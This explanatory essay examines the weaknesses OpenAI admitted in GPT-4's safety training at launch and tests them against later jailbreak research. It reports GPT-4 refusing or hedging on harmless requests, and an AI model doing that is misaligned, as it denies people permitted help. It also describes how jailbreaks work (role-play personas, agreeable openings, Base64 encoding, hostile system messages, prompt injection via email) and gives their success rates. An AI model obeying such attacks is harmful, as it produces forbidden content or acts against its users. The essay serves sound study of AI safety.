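# The weaknesses OpenAI admitted in GPT-4's safety training at launch, and how well they predicted later problems

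## What OpenAI published in March 2023 and which weaknesses it admitted

GPT-4 is a large language model, a program that produces text by predicting one word after another. OpenAI, the American company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, released it on 14 March 2023 as the successor to GPT-3.5. Paying ChatGPT subscribers could use it immediately, up to a usage cap. Developers had to join a waiting list for the API, which lets outside companies build products on OpenAI's models.

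Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI spent six months training it to refuse harmful requests and to handle sensitive ones with care. In the launch documents, OpenAI described the progress and the remaining weaknesses of this safety training: people could still trick GPT-4 into producing forbidden content, the model could be too cautious with harmless questions, and users might come to trust it more than it deserved. More than three years of evidence has accumulated since, so it is possible to check how well OpenAI's account predicted later problems.

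### Three documents, one of them edited later

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) mainly describes what the model can do, such as score in the top 10% on a simulated bar exam. Only the sixth section, "Risks & mitigations", is about safety. OpenAI withheld the model's size, training data and training method, citing competition and safety, so outsiders had to judge the safety claims mostly from the model's behaviour.

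OpenAI attached the *GPT-4 System Card* to the report. The card describes the model's risks, the measures OpenAI took against them and what remains unsolved. It starts on page 41 and takes up more than half of the combined document, which Willison (2023), a software developer who blogs about language models, put at 98 pages on the day of the launch. The third document, OpenAI's blog post announcing the model, is much shorter than the other two and contains the bluntest sentence about system messages.

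OpenAI changed the system card after the launch, but the later copy on its website has no revision date and does not mark the changes. That copy has a paragraph about requests in Morse code that got past GPT-4's refusals and produced images through DALL-E 3. OpenAI released DALL-E 3 only in the autumn of 2023, so the paragraph cannot have been in the March version. The later copy also adds "Interactions with other systems" to the eleven areas of risk listed in March. Another sentence in it dates an internal adversarial test of the finished model to 10 March 2023, four days before the release.

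The March 2023 technical report and the opening parts of the March version of the system card are safer sources for the launch than the edited copy of the card. A sentence in the edited copy counts as a launch admission only if the March text makes the same point, because OpenAI may have written it later.

### GPT-4-early and GPT-4-launch

OpenAI finished GPT-4's main training in August 2022 and that month began recruiting outside specialists to look for ways the model could do harm. It eventually recruited more than 50, from fields such as cybersecurity, chemistry and law. They worked with several versions, and the card compares two of them. OpenAI had tuned GPT-4-early to follow instructions, with minimal safety measures. It gave GPT-4-launch, the version it released to the public, further training for helpfulness and harmlessness. OpenAI did not use the raw model for comparison because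 the specialists found it hard to work with.

Much of the card consists of prompts shown with two answers, a harmful one from GPT-4-early and a refusal from GPT-4-launch. OpenAI warned that it had picked these examples by hand, so they illustrate a risk without measuring it. In one figure with seven prompts, GPT-4-launch refuses six but complies with the seventh, which asks for an antisemitic statement worded to get past Twitter's moderators. That prompt uses no special trick.

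The figures in the documents compare GPT-4 with GPT-3.5. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often and handled sensitive requests, such as those about medical advice or self-harm, in line with company policy 29% more often. On RealToxicityPrompts, which tests whether a model completes sentence fragments from the web with offensive text, GPT-4 produced toxic text 0.73% of the time, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5. These are real improvements, but they do not show how well GPT-4 resists someone determined to break it, because OpenAI published no attack success rate, the share of test requests for which an attack obtains the forbidden content.

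### How training produces a refusal

The method behind most of this is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that human raters prefer. As OpenAI described it in the card, human trainers first write model answers to a range of prompts, and the model learns to imitate them. Next, the model produces several answers to the same prompt, and the trainers rank them. OpenAI uses these rankings to train a second program, the reward model, to predict how much the average rater would like a given answer. Finally, GPT-4 generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts GPT-4 to make high-scoring answers more likely.

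OpenAI trained GPT-4 to refuse some requests by telling its raters to reward refusals for certain classes of prompts. If a prompt asks how to build a bomb and the model produces both a recipe and "I can't help with that", the raters rank the refusal higher. The reward model then learns to score such answers highly, and GPT-4 becomes more likely to give them. OpenAI added a further reward from rule-based reward models, which are GPT-4 classifiers that grade answers against a written rubric.

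This procedure gives the model a tendency to respond in certain ways, shaped by the prompts in the training set and by what the raters had been told about them. It doesn't remove the bomb recipe from what the model has learned or add a rule against explaining it. OpenAI traced some of the remaining misbehaviour to instructions to raters that were too vague, which could lead the trained model to help with a crime or refuse an innocent question.

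### The admissions

The table compares the March 2023 wording of six of OpenAI's admissions with the wording in the edited card. In these admissions, a jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce content it was trained to refuse. A system message is text placed before the conversation, normally by a product's developer, that sets how the model behaves. Hedging means adding caveats or non-committal wording to an answer, and overreliance means trusting or depending on a model more than its reliability warrants.

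| Admission | Launch wording, March 2023 | Wording in the edited card |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jailbreaks remain | Report, section 6: "there still exist 'jailbreaks'" | Card, section 3.1: training "does not fully solve the problem" |
| System messages are a strong attack | Blog post, "Steerability": "the easiest way to 'jailbreak' the current model" | Card, Figure 10: "one of the most effective methods of 'breaking' the model currently" |
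| Models stay brittle after RLHF | Report, section 6: "can still be brittle on unsafe inputs" | Card, section 3.1: "still quite brittle" |
| The model hedges and over-refuses | Report, section 6: "refusing innocuous requests or excessively hedging" | Card, section 2.13: "still displays a tendency to hedge in its responses" |
| Users may rely on it too much | Card, section 2.2: "leading to overreliance on them by users" | Card, section 2.13: "users excessively trust and depend on the model" |
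| Training needs other safeguards around it | Report, section 6: "deployment-time safety techniques like monitoring for abuse" | Card, section 5: "other interventions like use policies and monitoring" |

All six have a counterpart in the March text, so none depends on the later edits. But the wording differs, and some of the differences change the meaning.

OpenAI's blog post called system messages the easiest way to jailbreak GPT-4. That is a different claim from calling them the most effective way, since an attack can take little skill and still fail often, or work nearly every time but take hours to prepare. The remark appears in brackets in a passage inviting developers to try system messages, so a developer reading about the new feature would have seen the warning. The report also used adversarial system messages as its example of a jailbreak that still worked, and it pointed to Figure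 10 of the system card, so the figure was part of the launch. The report's abstract does not mention the weakness.

"Quite brittle" is the phrase people are most likely to quote from the card, but it describes the models after ordinary RLHF, before OpenAI added the rule-based reward models and other refinements. OpenAI described the final result more mildly in the card's abstract, which was already there in March, writing that its measures "are limited and remain brittle in some cases". The abstract doesn't specify which cases.

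Similarly, OpenAI attributed the tendency to refuse innocuous requests to GPT-4-early and presented later training as the remedy, but it wrote without qualification that GPT-4 still hedged. In the section on overreliance, OpenAI counted hedging language among its defences against misplaced trust, but a few paragraphs later it reported early studies in which the model's cautious manner seemed to make users trust it more. If that is right, hedging adds to the misplaced trust it was meant to prevent.

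The admission in the last row of the table follows from the others. Safety training had made bad behaviour harder to elicit but not impossible, so OpenAI concluded that it also had to monitor how people used the model. By March it had already trained classifiers, which are programs that sort text into categories such as hate speech, and built them into its monitoring of the API.

### What the card left out

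OpenAI declared two things "explicitly out of scope" for the card: custom fine-tuning, in which a customer trains the model further on its own data, and image input. The second omission fits the state of the product at launch, when the public could send GPT-4 only text and OpenAI was testing images with a single partner. OpenAI covered image input later in a separate document, the *GPTV System Card*, which dates the start of early access to March 2023. A few people were therefore using the model that could read images when the card on the text-only version came out.

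OpenAI ruled fine-tuning out of scope in the introduction to the GPT-4 system card. This told readers that the company had not analysed the risk, but not that the risk was serious, so it should not be counted as an admitted weakness or as evidence that OpenAI foresaw a problem. It would also be unfair to call the gap concealment, since OpenAI disclosed it in the introduction.

### Forecast, warning, disclaimer

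How much credit an admission deserves depends on what kind of statement it is. A forecast is a claim about the future that events can contradict. The technical report contains a good example, though it concerns programming rather than safety. Before GPT-4's training ended, OpenAI registered predictions of its performance on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, by extrapolating from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. The predictions held up well for most groups of problems, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

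OpenAI published no such forecast about jailbreaks, such as the success rate it expected a year later or a date by which it hoped to close the gap. Among the six admissions, the closest to a forecast is a statement in the edited card that overreliance probably grows as models become more capable and reach more people. There OpenAI predicted an increase, and the prediction could turn out to be false.

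A warning describes a danger and the conditions under which it arises, without predicting how often or how soon it will occur. The March card warns about hallucinations, the false statements that language models make with confidence. OpenAI argued that they can become more dangerous as a model becomes more truthful, because users who find it right on subjects they know will stop checking it on subjects they don't. The call for monitoring "so long as these limitations exist" is also a warning, and the quoted words state its condition.

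The report's section on limitations includes the disclaimer that "great care should be taken when using language model outputs." It warns readers that the product may fail and leaves them to bear the consequences. No later event could refute this warning or confirm it in any interesting way. Such disclaimers are useful to lawyers and customers. The day after the launch, MoFo's *GPT-4 Release* (2023), a briefing from a law firm that names OpenAI as its client, directed readers assessing the model's risks to its stated limitations as well as its improvements.

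Most of the admissions in the table describe faults that OpenAI had already found in the model it was about to sell. "There still exist" is in the present tense, and the words "current" and "currently" limit both remarks on system messages to the GPT-4 of March 2023. In the same passage, OpenAI promised to keep making improvements. These admissions count as predictions only if the reader assumes that the faults would outlast the model.

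### The test for each admission

The same three questions therefore apply to every admission: how specific it was, whether the public already knew about the weakness, and whether later evidence matched it in kind, size and duration.

Readers can use a specific admission to decide where to look for problems. A company building a product on GPT-4 could do very little with "brittle in some cases", but it could act on "the system message is the easiest way in" the same afternoon, by testing that route or by not letting strangers write to the system message.

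OpenAI deserves less credit for predicting problems that were already widely known. By March 2023 it was close to common knowledge that jailbreaks persisted. In the card, OpenAI used "jailbreaks" as an established term for attacks on its models, and said that it had used data from the use of earlier models to defend against them. Pirate Wires (2023), an online publication, reported on 15 March that users could still jailbreak GPT, though it was "much harder now", and described a trick that users had allegedly played on previous versions. But outsiders could hardly have known how well system messages worked as attacks on GPT-4 before the first developers came off the waiting list, so OpenAI's ranking of them above other attacks was less of a repetition of common knowledge.

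The comparison with later evidence is the hardest part to apply. The launch documents contain no figure for how often jailbreaks succeeded, so later measurements can show only whether jailbreaks remained a small problem, as the report's tone suggests, or whether attackers who made an effort usually succeeded. If OpenAI fixed a fault within a few months, that would support the admission as a description of GPT-4 but tell us little about later models. If the same fault appears in the models of 2026, the admission would have described a problem that lasted beyond one product. It is also easy to overstate how closely a later problem resembles an admitted one. Hidden instructions in a web page that a model reads for a user resemble a hostile system message because both exploit the model's readiness to follow text, but the attacker, the victim and the remedy are different, so an admission about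 one does not automatically cover the other.

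## Jailbreaks that safety training did not stop

GPT-4 refuses to say which tools can cut down a stop sign, because OpenAI trained it not to help with crimes. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) defines a jailbreak attack on a prompt P that, like the stop sign question, asks for something the developer trained the model to avoid. The attacker sends a modified prompt, P′, and the attack succeeds if the model's answer to P′ is on topic for P.

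A user who sends a harmful prompt unaltered is making an ordinary harmful request, not attempting a jailbreak. If the model complies, as GPT-4-launch did when it wrote the antisemitic statement in OpenAI's figure, its safety training has a gap, but the user did not have to work around that training. A jailbreak also differs from an error, such as inventing a fact or misreading a question, because a jailbroken model may perform very well at a task its developer wanted it to decline.

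### Training on attacks

OpenAI trained GPT-4 to resist jailbreaks. According to the system card, labelers tried to get around the behaviour OpenAI wanted and ranked the model's answers, and OpenAI then trained the model on those rankings. OpenAI said this made GPT-4 more robust but did not fully solve the problem.

OpenAI didn't publish how large the improvement was, how many attacks the labelers tried or which kinds still worked. Labelers can supply only the attacks they think of, so the method's value depends on how far the training carries over to attacks that nobody at OpenAI tried.

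In Figure 10 of the card, OpenAI showed two attacks that worked on the finished model. One uses the system message, which the next section covers. In the other, an ordinary user asks GPT-4 to play two characters, one that answers as usual and one that answers in the opposite way, and the model agrees. The user then asks for a list of reasons to keep Asian children out of a school and supplies an insulting first entry. GPT-4 refuses to promote racism as the first character but completes the list as the second, then adds that the second answer goes against its programming.

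GPT-4 refused this request, as it had learned to do, but the instruction to give a second answer was enough to make it provide the list as well.

### Launch week

The first outside test favoured OpenAI. Alex Albert ran Jailbreak Chat, a website where people shared jailbreak prompts for ChatGPT. The day after GPT-4's release, he wrote in *Report #4* of his newsletter that he had tried all of the site's prompts, about 70, on the new model. Only seven worked well enough for him to call them high-quality. Most of the others still produced swearing and mildly offensive jokes but failed on requests such as instructions for building a weapon. Albert had found OpenAI's claimed 82% reduction in disallowed answers hard to believe, but after his test he thought it was about right.

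This was an informal test by one person, who didn't explain what counted as high-quality. More importantly, the prompts on the site dated from before GPT-4. OpenAI had used data from earlier models to prepare its defences, so a good result against old prompts was to be expected. The test showed that OpenAI had dealt with most of the known attacks, which is an achievement, but a smaller one than making the model hard to jailbreak.

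Albert expected new jailbreaks, though he thought they would take more careful work, and said he was already writing some. Others were writing them too, and Wei and colleagues cite a 2023 post by the computer scientist Boaz Barak that describes jailbreaking GPT-4 in Morse code.

### Why the attacks work

Wei and colleagues proposed two explanations, which they called competing objectives and mismatched generalization.

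Competing objectives arise because a model like GPT-4 is trained to continue text the way text on the web usually continues, to follow instructions, and to refuse harmful requests. Most prompts create no conflict among these, but an attacker can write one that does. Suppose a user makes a harmful request and asks the model to open its answer with a cheerful phrase of agreement. The model writes the phrase because it is harmless in itself, and training penalises refusing harmless instructions. A refusal is then very unlikely to come next, because people who have just agreed enthusiastically rarely go on to decline. The model's training in predicting text therefore pushes it towards the forbidden answer.

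Another attack of this type tells the model not to use the usual wording of a refusal. The model follows the instruction and avoids the words that refusals begin with, which makes it more likely to start answering. Once it has started, it tends to continue.

Wei and colleagues tested both explanations by changing only the part of each prompt that was thought to cause the failure. GPT-4 produced forbidden content for 22% of their test requests with the agreeable opening, but for only 6% with a plain greeting in its place. The ban on refusal wording worked for 25% of requests, and reversing its rules worked for none. This is fairly good evidence that the conflict between instructions and refusals causes these failures, and that a long, strange prompt isn't enough to cause them.

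They traced the conflict to the training objective. GPT-4 builds on InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, whose objective can be written roughly as

reward from raters − penalty for moving away from the earlier model + credit for still predicting ordinary text.

Under such an objective, safety training always trades off against what the model learned before. The model refuses only when the reward for refusing exceeds the penalty for writing text that the earlier model would have given a low probability.

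Mismatched generalization occurs because GPT-4 learned its abilities from text much broader than the set of prompts on which OpenAI trained it to refuse, so the safety training does not cover some of those abilities. Wei and colleagues' main example is Base64, a standard way of writing computer data as letters and digits. GPT-4 learned Base64 from the web and can follow instructions written in it, but the safety training probably contained few or no harmful requests in that form. When the researchers encoded their test requests and asked for encoded answers, GPT-4 gave forbidden content for 34% of them, compared with 3% for the same requests in plain English. Attackers can exploit the same gap with unusual output formats, requests buried among many others, and translation into other languages.

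GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weaker model, was less vulnerable to this attack, producing forbidden content for only 3% of the encoded requests. For 91%, the outcome was unclear because the model couldn't understand them. GPT-4's greater capability made it more vulnerable. Wei and colleagues concluded that making models larger would not by itself fix jailbreaks, since every new ability also needs safety training.

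Both explanations remain hypotheses about how GPT-4 works internally. OpenAI had withheld the details of its training, so Wei and colleagues could confirm the explanations only through the model's behaviour. But both explanations fit the role-play attack in OpenAI's figure, where the instruction to answer in a second voice competes with the refusal and the half-written list prompts the model to continue it.

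### A systematic test of GPT-4

For their main experiment, Wei and colleagues took 16 harmful requests that OpenAI had used to evaluate GPT-4 and 16 from safety tests by Anthropic, a competing developer. These requests were hard targets for an attacker because the companies had used such examples in safety training. The researchers combined each request with 30 prompt designs, one of which left the request unchanged, and sent the results to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. They read and labelled all the answers themselves. They marked an answer as unclear if it was neither a refusal nor on topic, such as a bath bomb recipe in reply to a question about bombs.

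Wei and colleagues took four of the designs from Albert's website, choosing the two most popular and the two with the highest effectiveness scores on 13 April 2023, a month after the launch. Three of the four obtained forbidden content from GPT-4 for at least half of the requests, and the most successful, a role-play prompt known as AIM, did so for 75%. The fourth failed every time. It had been Albert's top-rated prompt in launch week, when his scores still reflected GPT-3.5.

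Most of the simple attacks worked on less than half of the requests. The strongest attack combined several simple ones and worked on 94%. At least one attack succeeded on each of the 32 requests. The true rate could be lower, since a rate of 91% would still produce a perfect score on so few requests about one time in twenty. But Wei and colleagues also tested their three best attacks on 317 requests they had not looked at while designing the attacks, and at least one succeeded on 96% of them.

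The result for Claude v1.3 is the most relevant to OpenAI's method of training against known attacks. There is evidence that Anthropic had trained this model to refuse harmful role play, and all the role-play attacks failed on it, including the ones that worked on GPT-4. But the training left the model open to other kinds of attack, at least one of which succeeded for each of the 32 requests.

### Prompts in circulation

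*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is the most thorough survey of ordinary users' jailbreaks. It covers 15,140 prompts shared on Reddit, Discord and websites, and in open datasets, between December 2022 and December 2023. Of these, 1,405 were jailbreaks. Of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreaks, 79% did so only once. But 28 accounts kept revising theirs for more than 100 days, and one Discord user shared 36 jailbreaks over 250 days and quickly adapted them from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. One of the larger families of jailbreaks uses the design in OpenAI's Figure 10, which pairs a normal voice with a second that contradicts it.

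Shen and colleagues took five prompts from each of the eleven largest families and tested them on the March 2023 version of GPT-4, using 30 questions from each of 13 areas that OpenAI's usage policies restricted. They counted an attack as successful only if the model answered the question. If the question was how to build a botnet, a general description of what a botnet is did not count. The table gives the success rates for some of the areas.

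| Area | Asked directly | Average of 55 jailbreak prompts | Best prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Illegal activity | 1.3% | 54.4% | 100% |
| Malware | 7.3% | 56.8% | 100% |
| Physical harm | 12.0% | 46.9% | 100% |
| Political lobbying | 97.3% | 91.0% | 100% |
| All 13 areas | 44.2% | 68.5% | 99.9% |

The bottom row makes GPT-4 look worse than it was. The model answered nearly all direct questions on political lobbying and most of those on legal and financial advice, so a "successful" attack in these areas means little. The rows on crime, malware and physical harm are better evidence. GPT-4 usually refused direct questions on these topics, but about half of the attempts with a shared jailbreak prompt got an answer, and the most effective prompt always got one.

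Five of the prompts had success rates above 95% on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The oldest of the five had been online for more than 240 days, though it may not have worked the whole time. Shen and colleagues measured change over time only on GPT-3.5, where the average success rate was 68.5% in the March version, 67.1% in June and 10.3% in November. OpenAI had evidently made an effective change between June and November. The November version refused even to say what one plus one is if the question came inside one of the blocked prompts, which suggests that the safeguard was triggered mainly by the prompt rather than the request inside it. It was easy to get round, as small random changes to the wording raised the best prompt's success rate from 48% to as much as 86%.

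GPT-4 had changed in a similar way by January 2024. In *JailbreakBench*, Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) tried AIM on that month's version with 100 harmful requests, and it failed on all of them. They thought OpenAI had probably patched GPT-4 against AIM because the prompt was so popular. But an attack that uses software to search for a better variation of a hand-written template succeeded on 78% of the same requests. Zou and colleagues (2023) had shown that attacks found by software on open models can also work on closed ones, though in the *JailbreakBench* test their attack succeeded on only 4% of the requests to GPT-4.

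### How to read a success rate

If each jailbreak attempt on a model has an independent 10% chance of success, about 88% of people who try twenty times will succeed at least once (1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 0.88). The developer could still truthfully report that the model resists 90% of attacks.

Real attempts are rarely independent, though, so assuming they are can overstate or understate an attacker's chance of success. If the figure of 0.1 comes from a test in which one request in ten always succeeds and the other nine never do, twenty attempts at a random request still succeed only 10% of the time. Sending the same prompt again may add nothing, because a model with its randomness switched off gives the same answer each time. But attackers learn from their failures, so the twentieth attempt is usually better than the first. They also copy each other. If one prompt in ten works on every request, someone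 who has read online which one it is needs only one attempt.

The last case most closely matches what Shen and colleagues found. On the November version of GPT-3.5, the best prompt from the major families succeeded more than four times as often as the average one. Prompts from smaller families, which OpenAI may not have noticed, had an average success rate of 16.2%, but the best reached 86.7%. Someone who saw only the averages would have thought the problem was mostly solved.

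The choice of attack matters as much as the number of attempts. In Chao and colleagues' tests on Llama 2, an open model from Meta, three of the four attacks succeeded at most 3% of the time, while the fourth succeeded 90% of the time. Depending on which attacks were tested, the model could have looked nearly immune or nearly defenceless. An average over known prompts gives some indication of misuse by people who pick a prompt without much thought. The success rate of the best available attack is more informative about a determined attacker, but even that is a lower bound, because someone may find a better attack.

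### Do lenient graders inflate the numbers?

All these figures depend on what counts as a success. Chao and colleagues define a jailbreak as a prompt that gets the model to give an answer that meets the attacker's harmful goal, as judged by whatever grader the experimenter uses. Critics of the early research object that many graders counted an answer as harmful because it lacked the usual words of refusal, even if it was evasive, off topic or useless. Souly and colleagues (2024), who developed the StrongREJECT benchmark, judged the graders of the time to be poor and proposed more detailed criteria.

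Some automatic graders clearly do overcount jailbreaks. Chao and colleagues had three experts label 300 prompts and answers, then compared six automatic graders with the experts' majority verdict. A grader that searches for set phrases agreed with the experts only 56% of the time and marked 64% of the harmless answers as jailbreaks. At that rate, an attack that never worked could appear to succeed in most cases. The best grader, a large open model from Meta with a custom prompt, agreed with the experts 90.7% of the time. It wrongly flagged 11.6% of harmless answers and missed 5.5% of harmful ones. Graders can also undercount jailbreaks. One specialised safety model missed 61% of the harmful answers.

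Jailbreaks still often succeeded against GPT-4 when the grading was better. Chao and colleagues used their best grader to measure the 78% success rate on the January 2024 version of GPT-4. If its error rates were the same there as on the 300 examples, the corrected figure would be (0.78 − 0.116) / (1 − 0.116 − 0.055), or about 80%. The correction is rough, since error rates vary with the material, but it does not suggest that the 78% figure was greatly exaggerated. The objection to automatic graders also doesn't apply to the results of Wei and colleagues, who read every answer themselves.

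The harder part of the objection concerns whether the jailbroken answers were useful. Wei and colleagues deliberately did not grade the accuracy of on-topic answers, and could say only that jailbroken answers often looked informative and accurate. Chao and colleagues' tests generated only 150 tokens per answer by default, roughly a paragraph, so their grader often saw only the start of an answer and could not tell whether the whole would have helped anyone. This matters a lot for instructions on making a weapon, since wrong instructions may be worthless, but not for racist abuse, where the text itself is the harm. The evidence is therefore strong that attackers could get past GPT-4's refusals, but much weaker on how much dangerous help they got.

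### Models of 2025

By the time OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, it was testing jailbreaks and ordinary refusals separately. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* reports that the model avoided unsafe answers to 85% of a deliberately challenging set of requests, compared with 92% for o1, a model trained to reason before it answers. On requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations, both models scored 98%. OpenAI still described drawing an accurate line between refusing and answering as "an ongoing challenge". These figures measure refusal of unsafe requests, not resistance to jailbreaks, but they affect how attack results should be read. If a model already answers 15% of the challenging requests unsafely, an attack that had no effect would still appear to succeed on 15% of them.

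OpenAI also compared its own models with Anthropic's Claude 4 models, released in 2025. It reported that Claude did less well on jailbreak tests than OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI had a stake in that ranking, and a ranking doesn't show how often attacks succeed on the better model. In one jailbreak scenario, the Claude models held up better with their reasoning switched off than with it on, so the more capable setting was easier to attack, as with GPT-4 and encoded requests in 2023. This result is harder to attribute to OpenAI's self-interest because it compares Claude only with itself.

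## Attacks through the system message

A company that builds a homework service on GPT-4 can use the system message to tell the model to act as a patient tutor who gives hints. The company writes the message once, and its software adds it to the start of every student's conversation. The students don't need to see it. When OpenAI launched GPT-4, it presented system messages as an alternative to ChatGPT's standard personality, which had a fixed tone, style and length of answer. Developers could now describe in plain language the style and task they wanted.

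In March 2023, only developers admitted from OpenAI's API waiting list could write system messages, so few people could try the attack at first. But OpenAI said ChatGPT users would soon be able to write them too.

OpenAI allowed this customisation only "within bounds". It said system messages were the easiest way to jailbreak GPT-4 and conceded that the model did not keep to those bounds perfectly. In the system card, OpenAI called the attack "one of the most effective methods" of breaking the model and gave an example in Figure 10. A two-sentence system message assigns the model the views of an incel (a member of an online subculture of men who resent women for rejecting them), offers an academic purpose as the excuse, and instructs the model to promote those views subtly. A user then asks what the model thinks about women, and GPT-4-launch answers with a string of contemptuous generalisations.

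The example is fairly mild because GPT-4 attributed these opinions to incels, but the user had asked an ordinary question. In the role-play jailbreak in the same figure, the user who tricks the model also reads the answer. But a developer can write a hostile system message for a chatbot that other people use, and those people may not know why it answers as it does.

### Why obedience helps the attacker

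The weakness follows from three premises:

1. OpenAI trains the model to follow the system message, because developers can't build products on a model that ignores their instructions.
2. Anyone with API access can write a system message, including someone who wants forbidden content.
3. A model that follows system messages more closely also follows hostile ones more closely, unless it gives some rules priority over the message.

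If all three are true, every improvement in the model's obedience to developers also helps attackers, until OpenAI ranks some rules above the developer's text. OpenAI intended GPT-4's trained refusals to be such rules, but Figure 10 shows that an instruction in the system message could override them.

This is another case of the competing objectives that Wei and colleagues described. It is harder to fix than the others because developers often have good reasons to change what the model may say. OpenAI's example in the card was a death threat, which is unacceptable from a chatbot for children but may be fine in a story. Only the developer knows which product the model is used in, and the system message is the natural place to state it. A model that ignored system messages on sensitive subjects would be safer but much less useful.

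The third premise needs evidence. If it is true, then of two models with similar safety training, the one that follows instructions better should behave worse under a hostile system message.

### GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 under hostile system messages

*DecodingTrust* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared the March 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on eight aspects of trustworthiness. In one experiment, the models continued 1,200 sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts that tend to elicit offensive text and 1,200 harmless ones. They did this first with an ordinary system message, which calls the model a helpful assistant, and then with a hostile one, which told the model it need not follow OpenAI's content policy and encouraged rude and toxic language.

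Each model wrote 25 continuations of each opening, and an automatic classifier scored them for toxicity from 0 to 1. The table shows the share of openings with at least one continuation that scored 0.5 or more, followed in brackets by the average of each opening's highest score. GPT-3, the older model in the first row, had no training to follow instructions and no RLHF.

| Model | System message | Harmless openings | Toxic openings |
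| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3 (largest version) | None | 31% (0.43) | 100% (0.84) |
| GPT-3.5 | Ordinary | 1.2% (0.13) | 32% (0.37) |
| GPT-4 | Ordinary | 0.3% (0.11) | 31% (0.38) |
| GPT-3.5 | Hostile | 99% (0.76) | 98% (0.86) |
| GPT-4 | Hostile | 100% (0.91) | 100% (0.94) |

Safety training had nearly eliminated toxic continuations of harmless openings under the ordinary system message, but the hostile message made GPT-4 more toxic than GPT-3, which had never had safety training.

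The percentages are less dramatic than they look, because an opening counts if just one of its 25 continuations is toxic. If each continuation had an independent 17% chance of being toxic, 99% of openings would produce at least one (1 − 0.83^25 ≈ 0.99). The average highest scores are more informative here, and they are also higher for GPT-4 than for GPT-3.5. A more serious problem is that Wang and colleagues repeated the hostile instructions in the user's turn to reinforce them, so the experiment can't show how much the system message contributed.

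Wang and colleagues' experiment on stereotypes is cleaner, because they varied the system message and put only the task and a statement in the user's turn. They wrote 1,152 statements by combining 16 stereotypes, each in three wordings, with 24 demographic groups, and asked the models 25 times whether they agreed with each one. Compared with an ordinary system message, one that permitted offensive statements raised the share of answers agreeing with the stereotype by 0.8 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and 5.7 for GPT-4. Telling the models to be biased against the group named in the statement raised it by a further 34.6 points for GPT-3.5 and 53.5 for GPT-4.

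The third premise predicts this result. Permission had little effect, while a direct order had a large one, especially on the model that was better at following orders. Wang and colleagues offered the same explanation, though only as a possibility, since GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 differ in many other ways. They were also concerned that system messages had little influence on GPT-3.5. If so, this partly explains why GPT-3.5 did better, and its refusals may have been no harder to overcome than GPT-4's. That would still support the premise, because a model that is less influenced by system messages is also harder to attack through them.

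A further experiment supports OpenAI's claim that system messages were the easiest way to jailbreak GPT-4. Wang and colleagues wrote 33 hostile system messages and sorted them into plain instructions, role play, disguised tasks and requests to answer in the form of a computer program. Plain instructions produced the most toxic text on average. Role play was generally less effective, perhaps because the long, complicated set-ups confused the models, although the single most effective message combined a role with plain instructions. An attacker who could write the system message therefore needed little ingenuity, whereas the strongest attack in Wei and colleagues' tests had to combine several tricks.

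OpenAI's other claim, that the attack was among the most effective, is harder to confirm. Testing it would require sending GPT-4 the same attack as a system message and as a user message, which Wang and colleagues did not do. They found GPT-4 more vulnerable than GPT-3.5 to jailbreaks in either kind of message, so it was more obedient to users as well as developers. Their system-message experiments on toxicity and stereotypes also provide little evidence about whether system messages would have produced instructions for a serious crime.

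### Developers, users and outside text

A hostile developer is only one of three kinds of attacker who can exploit a model's readiness to follow instructions.

| Attack | Who writes it | Whose instructions it defeats | Who is likely to suffer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hostile developer | The author of the system message | OpenAI's | Users of the product, or the public |
| User overriding a developer | The user, in the conversation | The developer's | The developer |
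| Prompt injection | A stranger, in a web page, email or file that the model reads | The user's and the developer's | The user |

A student who tricks a tutoring bot into revealing a solution overrides the developer's rule but asks for nothing that OpenAI forbids. Prompt injection is more dangerous when the model can act. For example, an assistant asked to read the latest email could forward the user's whole inbox to a stranger if it obeys an instruction contained in that email.

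OpenAI covered only hostile developers in Figure 10 and the conclusion of the card. It did not discuss users who override a developer's rules, and it did not mention prompt injection in the main text. The edited copy of the card describes a test in which prompt injection could easily have come up. A chemist connected GPT-4 to tools for searching the web, searching the literature and checking whether a compound was for sale, and used them to find purchasable alternatives to a leukaemia drug. OpenAI was asking whether such a user could obtain dangerous chemicals, and did not consider that a document found by the search might contain instructions of its own.

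OpenAI's warning about system messages did not cover prompt injection, so it should not count as a prediction of that problem. The omission matters because the problem was already public. Simon Willison had written about prompt injection attacks on GPT-3 in September 2022. Developers were exposed even if their model had no web access. Many asked a model to summarise a text by pasting it directly after their own instruction, which gave the model no reliable way to tell where the instruction ended.

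### Training an order of priority

OpenAI's main remedy is to train models to prioritize instructions by their source, in an order called the instruction hierarchy. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), an OpenAI paper, compared the language models of the time to a computer that runs every program with full privileges. The models received system messages, user messages and tool outputs with labels that told them apart, but often gave them all the same weight. The paper proposed that models put the system message first, the user second and text from tools, such as search results, last.

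A model that ignored everything below the system message would be useless. A developer's car sales bot, for example, should comply when a user asks it to speak Spanish, because the request fits the developer's purpose, but not when the user tells it to sell a car for a dollar. Wallace and colleagues called the first kind of instruction aligned and the second misaligned, and they built different training examples for each.

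For aligned instructions, OpenAI's researchers split requests such as "write a 20-line poem in Spanish" into parts: write a poem, use Spanish, write 20 lines. They placed the parts at different levels of the hierarchy and trained the model to answer as it would have answered the whole request. This teaches it to follow a user's instructions when they add to the developer's.

The researchers trained the model to answer as if it had never seen misaligned instructions. In tasks such as translation, any instruction inside the text is just more text to translate. To get the right answers for these tasks, they used a temporary system message that told a model to treat everything as data. They had GPT-4 discard the cases where the attack still succeeded, then removed the temporary message and trained on the remaining examples. The model thus learned to behave as if the message were there. For web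 browsing, they used reinforcement learning to train a second model to write instructions that misled the first when placed in search results. They then trained the first model to give its original answer despite those instructions.

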